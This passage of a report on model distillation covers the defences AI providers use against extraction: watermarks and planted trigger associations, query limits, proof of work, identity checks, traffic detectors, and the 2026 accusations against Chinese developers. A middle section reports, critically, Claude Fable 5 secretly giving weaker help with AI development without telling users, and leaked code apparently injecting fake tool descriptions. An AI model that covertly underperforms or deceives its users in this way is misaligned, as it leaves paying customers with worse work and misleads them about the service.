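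Ma and colleagues used their rewriter to plant an association between a trigger and a target, such as an unusual word and another word that always accompanies it. They planted it in only 10% of the reasoning texts, whereas the token-based marks they compared it with were in all of them. To test a suspect model, the provider sends prompts containing the trigger and checks whether the target appears in the answers.

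With five queries, this test detected nearly all the copies and raised no false alarms, except with one student model, Llama-3.2-3B. For a student with 8 billion parameters, one query was almost always enough, while the best competing method, which also marked 10% of the texts, succeeded about 30% of the time.

These results are strong on detection but less convincing on false accusations. Ma and colleagues ran 100 trials in each setting, and no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a provider that screened 40 innocent models would accuse about one of them on average. The trials also varied the prompts rather than the models, so they cover only a few of the innocent models a provider might encounter. Trials on many unrelated models would give a better estimate.

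A correct detection can also mislead, because it shows that marked text reached the training data but not how it got there. Customers publish answers from language models, and another developer may collect them from the web without ever querying the API. This matters if the provider wants to use the detection as evidence in court.

Planting associations is also riskier than nudging word choice. An odd phrase in the solution to a mathematics problem may not matter, but in a summary of a patient's notes it would be an error. A provider could keep such marks out of medical answers and still have plenty of other text to mark.

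### Fingerprints

A fingerprint identifies the model itself. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a developer releases a model's parameters under a restrictive licence and wants to recognise the model after someone has fine-tuned it. The developer can train the model to give a particular reply to a secret prompt, then send that prompt to any product it suspects of using the model.

A fingerprint, consisting of a secret prompt and its reply, works if the suspect product contains the developer's own parameters, perhaps with some changes. A student model trained on API answers has different parameters, and its training data probably doesn't include the secret prompt or its reply, because neither appears in ordinary answers. A provider that fears distillation therefore needs a watermark spread through the answers that extractors collect. If it also fears that the parameters will leak, it needs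 a fingerprint too.

### The American agencies' advice

In a joint advisory published in September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a very large scale. Besides better detection and intelligence sharing, the agencies recommended that American companies "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". The aim is to make large distillation campaigns less profitable.

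Altering answers is attractive because the extractor may not notice. An extractor who receives a refusal knows that the provider has detected them and can open another account, but one who receives slightly worse answers may pay for them for months and train a model on them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) is about finding alterations that are harder to detect.

But the advisory also reports that the Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A company spending millions on a model can afford to compare answers from several accounts. Subtle alterations may therefore mislead an honest customer for longer than they mislead an extractor, because a small business that the provider has wrongly flagged will probably never think to make this comparison.

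### Weakened answers in Claude Fable 5

The clearest public example of secretly weakened answers had a related purpose. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety. One paragraph disclosed that the model would give less effective help with developing advanced language models, for instance with the systems used to train them, without telling the user. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, the methods included modifying the user's prompt and using "steering vectors", which change a model's internal calculations as it writes.

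Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 30,000 requests a day on a service that answered 100 million. Anthropic argued that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that the restriction would avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms.

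Researchers objected within hours. Lambert, who studies open models, called it appalling to lose access to a work tool in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that users worried they had paid for a model that wasn't doing what they expected.

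Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible within about two days. A flagged request now goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is supposed to know, but the notice can be easy to miss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer. Independent testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

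The episode shows that a large provider was willing to weaken answers secretly, but not that it did so to counter distillation. According to the original system card, Anthropic's measures against distillation attempts were visible to the user, unlike this measure.

Evidence of hidden alterations aimed at distillation is weaker. Libon and colleagues cite a March 2026 leak of Claude Code's source code, not a statement by Anthropic. The code appeared to show that Anthropic's API silently added descriptions of nonexistent tools to some sessions. An extractor who trained a student model on those sessions might teach it to call tools that don't exist. Providers openly summarise their models' reasoning, but customers can see that they are getting a summary. No provider is publicly known to have confirmed that it secretly worsens the answers it gives suspected distillers.

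### The wrongly flagged customer

Any method of identifying distillers will sometimes flag an honest customer. If the provider refuses to answer, the customer can complain, explain the unusual traffic or move to a competitor. If the provider secretly returns worse answers, the customer pays the full price, builds on the mistakes and may pass them on to people with no connection to the provider. An auditor flagged by mistake and given worse answers would publish results about a model that other customers don't use.

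A higher threshold for suspicion would reduce the number of honest customers who receive worse answers. Suppose a provider has a million honest customers and 500 extractors. A detector that flags 80% of the extractors and 0.1% of the honest customers would flag 400 extractors and 1,000 honest customers, so most of those given worse answers would be honest. A stricter detector might flag only 250 extractors and 50 honest customers. The provider would miss 150 more extractors, and the 50 honest customers would still have no way of finding out that their answers had been altered.

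Open refusal or suspension deals with that second problem. However, a determined extractor will try again elsewhere, and the advisory describes companies that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. Refusal can still protect a particular ability. Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions foiled a rival's attempt to distil that skill. Refusal also gives the extractor no training data, whereas a moderately altered answer may still be useful after further training. Antidistillation sampling did little lasting damage in the later tests, so secretly altering answers does not seem worth the risk of losing honest customers.

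A provider that suspects an account of copying its model but isn't sure could mark the answers it sends that account more heavily rather than lower their quality. A wrongly flagged customer would then lose little, and the provider would have a better chance of recognising a copy.

For medical and safety-critical uses, providers should follow a stricter rule and either answer requests properly or refuse them openly. Zhao and colleagues note that protection and accuracy are especially hard to balance in high-stakes applications. If a hospital's software queries a model about a drug dose, a subtly worse answer could injure a patient, and no reduction in an extractor's profits would justify that.

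These requests are hard to identify because a question about a dose looks much the same whether it comes from a hospital, a pharmacy student or an extractor collecting medical answers. Hospital software may also send thousands of similar questions a day, which is the kind of traffic that attracts suspicion. A provider could exempt customers who register a medical use, but it would have to check who they are, because extractors would have a reason to register falsely.

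## Query limits, prices and identity checks

A provider can also limit how many answers an extractor gets without changing the answers themselves. A rate limit caps the number of queries an account can send per minute, while a quota caps the total, usually per day or month. The provider can charge for each query and restrict who may open an account.

Suppose an extractor needs $n$ queries. Each query costs $p$, each account costs $a$ to open, and the provider allows each account $r$ queries a minute and $q$ in total. With $k$ accounts, the job takes $n/(rk)$ minutes. The quota forces the extractor to open at least $n/q$ accounts, which brings the bill to about

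$$n\left(p + \frac{a}{q}\right)$$

If an account costs $a$ to open and allows $q$ queries, the quota adds $a/q$ to the price of each query, which is nothing when accounts are free. A rate limit only delays an attacker, who can shorten the delay by using more accounts. The attack on the final layer of OpenAI's ada model took up to 20 million queries. At 60 queries a minute, one account would need about 231 days to send 20 million queries, and 100 accounts would need about 2.3 days.

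### Small models

The attack on an Amazon model of handwritten digits took 650 queries. At the $0.50 per 1,000 queries that Google charged in 2016, they would cost about 33 cents. With a limit of ten queries a minute, the attack would take 65 minutes, and with a limit of one a minute, just under 11 hours.

A quota low enough to stop the attack would also stop honest customers. A small lender that scores 25 applications a day sends 650 queries in 26 days. In the same research, copying a logistic regression took an average of 41 queries, which this lender would send in less than two days.

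Raising the price doesn't help much either. For 650 queries to cost $10,000, each would have to cost more than $15. A bank might pay that to assess a mortgage, but a shop that checks a million card payments for fraud would pay over $15 million. No query limit or price that honest customers could accept would stop an extraction this small.

### Language models

Limits look more promising for language models, because copying their abilities takes far more queries, but the companies behind the campaigns of 2026 spread their queries over thousands of accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account over the entire campaigns.

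The later figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and, for OpenAI, from the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers, against Anthropic | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Alibaba, against Anthropic, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
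| Xiaomi, against Anthropic, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 270 |
| Moonshot, against Anthropic, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |
| Several operators, against OpenAI, July 2026 | 16,000 | over 4,000 | under 4 |

Even on Alibaba's busiest day, the average account sent only one request every 100 seconds, so a per-minute limit would hardly have mattered. A quota of 100 requests a day would have forced Alibaba to use about 30,000 accounts that day instead of 3,500. That quota would have made no difference to the average Moonshot account, which sent fewer than six requests a day. But a programmer whose coding agent sends a request after every step could use it up in an afternoon.

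Use per account varied between campaigns. In the earlier campaigns, Moonshot had over 3.4 million exchanges through what Anthropic calls hundreds of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each, so a quota would have hindered Moonshot more than the overall average suggests. The OpenAI figure counts only requests that matched an extraction pattern, and the same accounts may have sent others.

Price is a weak barrier for a company that wants to train a competitive model. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, they would have cost between $1.5 million and $4 million. Spread over 24,000 accounts, that is roughly $60 to $170 each, which would look normal for a small software company.

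Extractors may not pay the official price. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, citing the think tank ChinaTalk, reports that developers in China can buy Claude tokens for as little as 10% of the usual price. These discounts are possible partly because some resellers use stolen credit cards and API keys. If a provider doubled its prices, honest customers would pay the full increase, but these resellers' customers might pay very little more.

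The cost of opening an account can make a much bigger difference. If a fraudulent account costs $1, then 24,000 of them cost $24,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of the tokens. At $100 each, they cost $2.4 million, about as much as the tokens. Quotas and rate limits start to work only when accounts are expensive to replace, so limiting the number of identities an extractor can use matters most.

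### Making the user's computer work

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes making the user's computer spend time solving a puzzle before the API releases an answer. The method leaves the answers unchanged but makes the puzzles harder for users who seem to be drawing an unusual amount of information out of the model.

The provider sends a string of characters, and the user's computer must find an ending to add so that the hash of the whole string, a number made by scrambling the text, starts with $k$ zeros in binary. The computer can only try endings until one works, which takes $2^k$ attempts on average, or about 1,000 for $k = 10$ and a million for $k = 20$. The provider can check the solution with one calculation.

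To decide how hard the puzzle should be, the provider needs to know how much each answer reveals. Dziedzic and colleagues estimate this with a measure borrowed from differential privacy. The provider trains separate models on its own training data (250 in some of the tests) and has them vote on each query. If nearly all of them agree, the answer depends little on particular training records, so it reveals little about them. A close vote suggests that the answer reveals more.

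The measure imagines adding random noise to the votes and asks how likely the noise is to change the winner. For two labels with $n_1$ and $n_2$ votes, where $n_1$ is the larger, this probability is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\frac{n_1 - n_2}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and erfc is a standard function that falls from 1 towards 0 as the number in brackets grows. With $\sigma = 10$, a vote of 240 to 10 gives a probability of almost zero, while 130 to 120 gives about 24%. The second query would therefore have a much higher "privacy cost".

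The provider adds up these costs for each user and compares the total with that expected of an ordinary user after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the next puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

The tests used classifiers of small images, and the table shows the results for one that recognised ten kinds of object in colour photographs. The "ordinary user" sent random photographs of the kind the classifier was built for. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the classifier's answers, compared with 95.6% for the original.

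| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 65.7% |
| Extractor with photographs of other subjects | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| Same method, more queries | 30,000 | 8.2 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Extractor with invented images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
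| Extractor with photographs of the right kind | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |

The puzzles delayed ordinary users by about half a minute and made two of the attacks more than 100 times slower. However, the most accurate copy came from an extractor with suitable photographs, who was also delayed by only half a minute. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that such photographs may be hard to collect, but a rival lender or hospital already has real loan applications or patient records of its own.

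They also tested extractors who knew about the defence and chose queries with a low privacy cost. This reduced the work the extractors had to do, but in most cases it also made their copies less accurate.

Honest users with unusual data could face severe delays. In the second row of the table, the extractor's total privacy cost was only about 18% higher than the ordinary user's, yet its queries took over 130 times as long. A hospital with unusual patients could easily have a privacy cost that much higher than the ordinary user's, but the tests did not include such a user.

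The delays also cost an extractor little money. If renting a processor costs ten cents an hour, 24 hours of puzzles cost $2.40, and the extra month for the extractor with invented images costs about $73. An extractor can shorten the delay by splitting the puzzles among several machines. A provider could make the puzzles harder, but ordinary users would then wait longer too.

Proof of work also depends on identifying users, because the provider keeps a running total for each one. Suppose an account has drawn so much information that its next puzzle would take 10,000 seconds. If the extractor had split the same queries evenly between two accounts, each would have half the gap. Because puzzle time grows exponentially with the gap, each account's next puzzle would take only $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ seconds. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that every account must still solve its own puzzles, and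 suggest that a provider facing many fake accounts could price each query separately. They left testing this idea to future work.

In a later blog post, Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot mention charging more money for queries that reveal more, which would at least avoid wasting electricity. But measuring what a query reveals requires training dozens of models for the purpose, which no developer could afford for a large language model. The measurement also relies on a vote between labels, which has no obvious equivalent for a page of text. The method is therefore more realistic for small classifiers than for the models that companies are now trying to distil.

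### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks make accounts harder to obtain. In 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government identity document before giving them access to some of its models. If each document can be used to verify only one organisation, someone who wants 24,000 accounts needs 24,000 documents. A criminal can buy or forge documents, but this is harder than getting email addresses.

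When Anthropic sees signs that an account holder is reselling Claude without permission or operating from an unsupported country, it can require them to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. Most customers therefore never have to show a document, but an extractor may collect some answers before the check.

Anthropic has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says extractors exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts. It doesn't explain why extractors favoured these routes, but such programmes typically offer free or cheap access to people without an established business, which suits extractors.

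Providers can also give new customers fewer options. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped users of new API accounts from changing the messages that come before the model's reasoning, a common technique for extracting it. An extractor who replaces each banned account with a new one faces this restriction every time. Like OpenAI's rule about edited messages, it can also inconvenience honest developers.

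Regional restrictions apply to whole populations. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. Without the rule about subsidiaries, a Chinese developer could pass a location check by buying access through an office in Singapore. To enforce that rule, the provider has to find out who owns its customers, and owners can hide their involvement. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer MiniMax ran its own resale service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax.

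### Hosts and resellers

A provider's own checks on customers do little if extractors can reach its model through another company. CNAS explains that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. Amazon promises customers that it won't share their inputs or the model's answers with the model's developer. That promise protects honest businesses' confidential data, but it also means that Amazon has to do much of the checking.

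A routing service such as OpenRouter can send its customers' requests to providers under its own credentials. The service holds information that could identify the person behind a request, though CNAS says it has no obligation to share it. OpenRouter lets customers restrict their requests to models whose developers permit distillation, but an extractor can leave this setting off.

Other resellers exist to get round the restrictions. In China, people call them "transfer stations", and the most popular seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites has made over 50,000 sales. One reseller, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses. The ASIS International article *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes a White House memo of April 2026 that describes "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". This is consistent with the companies' figures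 but may be partly based on them.

In June 2026, most legal requirements for intermediaries to check their customers were still proposals. CNAS wanted the Commerce Department to put foreign routing services on its export blacklist if they had served extractors and lacked adequate customer checks. It acknowledged that blacklisting might not stop American companies from serving them, because the department did not treat API access as an export it could control. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the department that power. CNAS also proposed official guidance on customer verification for smaller American developers.

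Companies can agree on stricter checks even when no law requires them. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts that used its models through their services, and next plans to extend its own protections to models hosted by partners. This is sensible because extractors will tend to choose the host with the weakest checks. This approach can't cover software such as LiteLLM, which lets anyone run a routing service on their own computer, with no intermediary company to check users.

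### Who bears the burden

Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told American senators in April 2026 that many measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate activity and create barriers to ordinary commercial use (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). She also warned that restrictions on how American companies offer their products could make those companies less competitive.

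Small firms have the most trouble with these checks. A large company has registration papers, a payment history and staff to fill in forms, while a start-up may have only a new email address and a founder's credit card, which can make it look like a fraudulent account. If a provider asked a million small customers for documents and 2% gave up or were wrongly rejected, it would lose 20,000 honest customers, almost as many as the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's first report.

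A provider can't learn from an identity check alone what a customer intends to do with the model's answers. This matters for researchers. Toner notes that academics commonly distil commercial models in their work, and that people largely accept this as long as the academics aren't building a commercial competitor. Auditors may also have good reason to avoid registering under their own names, because a provider that recognised an auditor could give them better answers than other customers get.

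People in excluded countries can't gain access by showing identity documents, because the exclusion applies to an honest programmer in Shanghai as well as to an extractor. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes users who complain on social media that Anthropic suspended them without warning. Many turn to transfer stations. According to Anthropic, operators of these services often save their customers' conversations without consent, and some sell them to AI developers.

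Regional restrictions are therefore a doubtful way to keep a model confidential. Demand from ordinary users keeps the transfer stations in business, and their requests help to hide the extractor's. Lifting the restrictions would remove some of this concealing traffic, but it would also make it easier for Chinese developers to open accounts. Anthropic's national-security argument may still justify the restrictions, but the evidence so far doesn't show that the policy prevents much extraction.

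Identity checks also can't stop every kind of extraction. Someone with a stolen API key uses an identity that the provider has already approved. A developer can also buy saved conversations without opening an account, as the Chinese company SenseTime did. Identity checks therefore only make extraction harder, and nobody has published a measurement of how much harder.

Given that uncertainty, it makes sense for a provider to apply the strictest checks where extraction would do the most damage. For a credit-scoring model with a few hundred business customers, the provider can check and sign a contract with each one. A general language model has far more users, and its provider could allow light use without identification but require proof of identity for heavy use or detailed outputs such as logprobs. Independent researchers could qualify through a university or another trusted body, so that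 people without a company aren't automatically excluded. An extractor who sends four requests from each of 4,000 accounts would still avoid these checks, and the provider could detect that only by analyzing the accounts together.

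## Monitoring traffic and responding to extraction

To examine many accounts together, a provider has to decide what to log, how many queries to examine at a time, how to measure whether they are unusual, and how unusual they must be before it acts.

### An early detector

In 2019, Mika Juuti and colleagues published PRADA, a detector of extraction attacks on image classifiers. It stored each user's queries and measured the distance from each new image to the nearest one that user had already sent. Juuti and colleagues expected an honest user's distances to form a bell curve. Many extractors at the time made their queries by altering earlier images in regular steps, which produced many distances of about the same size. PRADA raised an alarm when a user's distances departed too far from a bell curve.

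This test works badly on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied PRADA's original procedure to queries meant for language models. The procedure raised alarms on 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of extractors, so an alarm did not help distinguish between them.

### Comparing batches of queries

A single extraction query often looks harmless, since it may be a sentence from Wikipedia or an ordinary medical question. Liu and colleagues therefore compare batches of incoming queries with batches of past queries that the provider believes came from honest users.

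Their detector needs only the text of each query. A small language model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The detector then examines a window of 1,500 queries, which can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. It compares this new batch $N$ with an honest batch $H$ using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

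$$\text{MMD}^2 = S_{HH} + S_{NN} - 2S_{HN}$$

$S_{HH}$ is the average similarity between two queries in the honest batch, $S_{NN}$ is the same average for the new batch, and $S_{HN}$ is the average similarity between a query from one batch and a query from the other. If both batches contain the same kind of traffic, the three averages are almost equal and the result is close to zero.

Suppose the queries in the honest batch have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another. A second honest batch might average 0.31, with an average of 0.30 between the two batches, which gives 0.30 + 0.31 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.01. An extractor's batch of medical questions might average 0.50, because the questions are all on one subject, but only 0.25 with the honest queries, which gives 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30.

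The provider can set the threshold without any examples of extraction. It compares 1,000 pairs of honest batches and finds the value that 95% of the results stay below. The detector then compares each new batch with 20 honest ones and raises an alarm if the average result exceeds the threshold. In the tests, only 0.3% of honest batches caused false alarms, even though 5% of the comparisons used to set the threshold exceeded it. The rate is probably lower because averaging 20 comparisons removes much of the random variation found in single comparisons.

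The tests paired queries from four published extraction methods with ordinary queries, such as film reviews, news articles and chatbot conversations, in 14 combinations. Liu and colleagues also adapted six older detectors to the same data. The table shows how often some of these detectors raised an alarm at different proportions of extraction queries in the batch. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points. SEAT looks for pairs of very similar queries, and DATE scores how unusual each text is.

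| Detector | No extraction (false alarms) | 5% extraction | 10% extraction | All extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100.0% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 99.3% |
| PRADA, adapted to text | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance caught more of the batches with very little extraction, but it also flagged one legitimate batch in seven. MMD balanced detection and false alarms much better. On one task, Liu and colleagues also tested extractors who adapted to the detector. Adapting reduced detection at 5% extraction from 84% to 70%, but it also reduced the copied model's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%.

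The detector depends heavily on the size of the window. In a smaller set of tests, it recognised 74.4% of batches in which 5% of the queries were extraction queries when the window was 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when it was 100. Since most accounts in the 2026 campaigns sent far fewer than 1,500 requests, the provider would have to pool queries from many accounts. An alarm would then show that some of the 1,500 queries were suspicious, but not who sent them.

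The false-alarm rate would probably be higher than 0.3% in a real service. In each test, the honest batches came from the same collection of text as the batches used to set the threshold, so the detector was never tested on honest customers with unusual needs, such as a hospital asking about drug doses.

The provider's past traffic may also contain unnoticed extraction. When Liu and colleagues mixed 5% extraction queries into the supposedly honest collection, the false alarm rate rose to 62.7%. At 10%, it reached 93.9%, and the detector missed every batch that contained 10% extraction queries. A provider would need to start with a trusted sample of honest traffic and keep updating it as customers' habits change.

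### A theoretical limit

Better statistics cannot solve the problem completely. Ari Karchmer proved this for models that can be written as decision trees of moderate size in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). The proof covers detectors that use only a user's queries, run in a reasonable time and let honest users through. For any such detector, there is an extractor who can copy the model without being recognised, because the extractor's queries look like an honest user's to anyone without a secret that only the extractor holds.

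The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is very hard. The problem is to find a secret string of bits from repeated answers about whether the sum of some of the bits is odd or even, when some of the answers, at random, are wrong. Cryptographers have found no fast method and generally believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

Karchmer's theorem shows only that some extraction can escape a detector of this kind, not that most does. The theorem assumes that the extractor can invent inputs, so it doesn't apply directly to a credit bureau that scores only real borrowers. It also doesn't cover evidence outside the queries, such as payment details or the timing of requests, and much of the evidence in the 2026 campaigns was of this kind.

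### Mostly honest suspects

As extractors become rarer, honest users make up a larger share of flagged accounts. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to extractors. A detector that catches 95% of extractors and has a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 95 extractors and 9,999 honest users. The next table shows how many honest users it would flag at lower false-positive rates.

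| False-positive rate | Extractors flagged | Honest users flagged | Extractors as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.3% | 95 | about 3,000 | 3.1% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a provider that closed every flagged account would shut out more than 100 honest customers for each extractor it stopped. Having an employee spend ten minutes checking each flagged account instead would take almost 1,700 hours. If the provider tested every account weekly and the errors were independent, the tests would flag about 41% of honest users at least once within a year.

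The same detector's flags are much more reliable during a large campaign. If 24,000 of the million accounts were fraudulent, it would flag 22,800 of them and 9,760 honest users, so 70% of the flagged accounts would be fraudulent. A provider therefore needs some idea of how common extraction is at the time to judge how reliable a flag is.

A second, unrelated check helps more than a slightly better detector. Suppose the provider also checks whether flagged accounts share payment details with other flagged accounts, and 95% of the extractors do but only 1% of the honest users. About 90 extractors and 100 honest users would remain from the 10,094 suspects. However, the second check helps this much only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. A university class may share a network, a payment account and an assignment, and so be flagged by both checks for the same innocent reason.

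### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

The companies began to publish their accusations in February 2026. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. On 12 February, OpenAI sent American lawmakers a memo about DeepSeek. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models and said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees.

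Anthropic and OpenAI later gave more figures. The figures for Anthropic's September report come from *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), an article on the Argentine news site Infobae.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Provider | Accused | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges |
| 23 February | Anthropic | Moonshot | over 3.4 million exchanges |
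| 23 February | Anthropic | MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges |
| 10 September | Anthropic | Alibaba | over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| 10 September | Anthropic | Moonshot | over 23 million exchanges, May to July |
| 10 September | Anthropic | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July |
| 10 September | Anthropic | Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million exchanges, June and July |
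| 30 September | OpenAI | People linked to Moonshot, for part of the activity | 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July |

In February, Anthropic described how it had recognised the campaigns. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete, transparent reasoning. Any customer might write that, but Anthropic saw tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It then used IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies to work out who was responsible.

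The evidence differed by company. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers. It matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public plans for new products. Anthropic noticed this campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

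The September report also named Xiaomi and SenseTime, for a total of seven Chinese developers. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) explains that the Alibaba accounts all used one fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning, so Anthropic could treat them as a single operation. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' questions to Claude. It said Moonshot then gave customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi.

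OpenAI's first detailed account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, concerns protected reasoning and dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the number of suspicious users had grown from 4,000 to 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI fully disrupted the campaign. The extractors exploited a flaw in how the service handled encrypted reasoning, which OpenAI has since fixed. OpenAI didn't say how many of the extractors' requests succeeded.

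OpenAI said on 20 November that it had detected several more campaigns during the year. According to Asianet Newsable, the company was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace had increased considerably over the summer. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI attributed part of this activity to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot.

### How strong the accusations are

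Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that say they were harmed, or from their government. Both companies compete with the developers they accuse. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. This doesn't make the accusations false, but outsiders have little means of checking them.

The accusations also contain several claims, some better supported than others. The claim that thousands of coordinated accounts sent these requests is quite credible, because the companies can count requests directly and their figures have no obvious inconsistencies. For example, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba over three months average about 1.6 million a day, which is consistent with a peak of almost 3 million. Outside researchers also confirmed that the flaw OpenAI described was real. But each company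 decides for itself which requests count as extraction, and none has published its error rate.

Who was behind the accounts is harder to check. Anthropic describes the kinds of evidence it used but hasn't released the evidence. OpenAI gave no evidence for linking the July campaign to Moonshot, and Johnson reports that it declined to say more "for security reasons". OpenAI also wasn't sure that all the activity came from one group. The case against Moonshot is stronger because both companies blame it, but they exchange information about suspicious accounts, so their conclusions may not be independent.

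Moonshot and China's government deny the charge. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot said in July that it had not created its model Kimi K3 through distillation. That statement does not entirely rule out the accusation, since a developer could train a model partly on Claude's answers and still deny having created it through distillation. At the time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

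The evidence is weakest on how much the accused developers gained, which nobody outside the companies has measured. The gain probably varies with the ability the developer wants to copy, according to an article on the law and policy site Just Security. Anthropic's claim that recent Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models goes further than its traffic figures support, because those figures measure how much material a developer collected, and the developer may have discarded most of it.

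*The distillation panic*, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter *Interconnects*, questions how unusual the conduct was and describes distilling closed models as a long-standing grey area. Elon Musk's xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, and Nvidia largely distilled its latest Nemotron models from openly available Chinese ones. These examples weaken the suggestion that only Chinese companies distil other companies' models. They are a poor defence of using stolen cards and false identities, however, and distilling an openly released model differs from secretly extracting a confidential one.

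### The joint advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory on the Chinese campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed public account so far. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They describe distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' AI development, basing this mainly on its scale and sophistication.

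The advisory's dates contain a mistake. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek took data from a list of American models to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. DeepSeek could not have queried either model as a customer by mid-2025.

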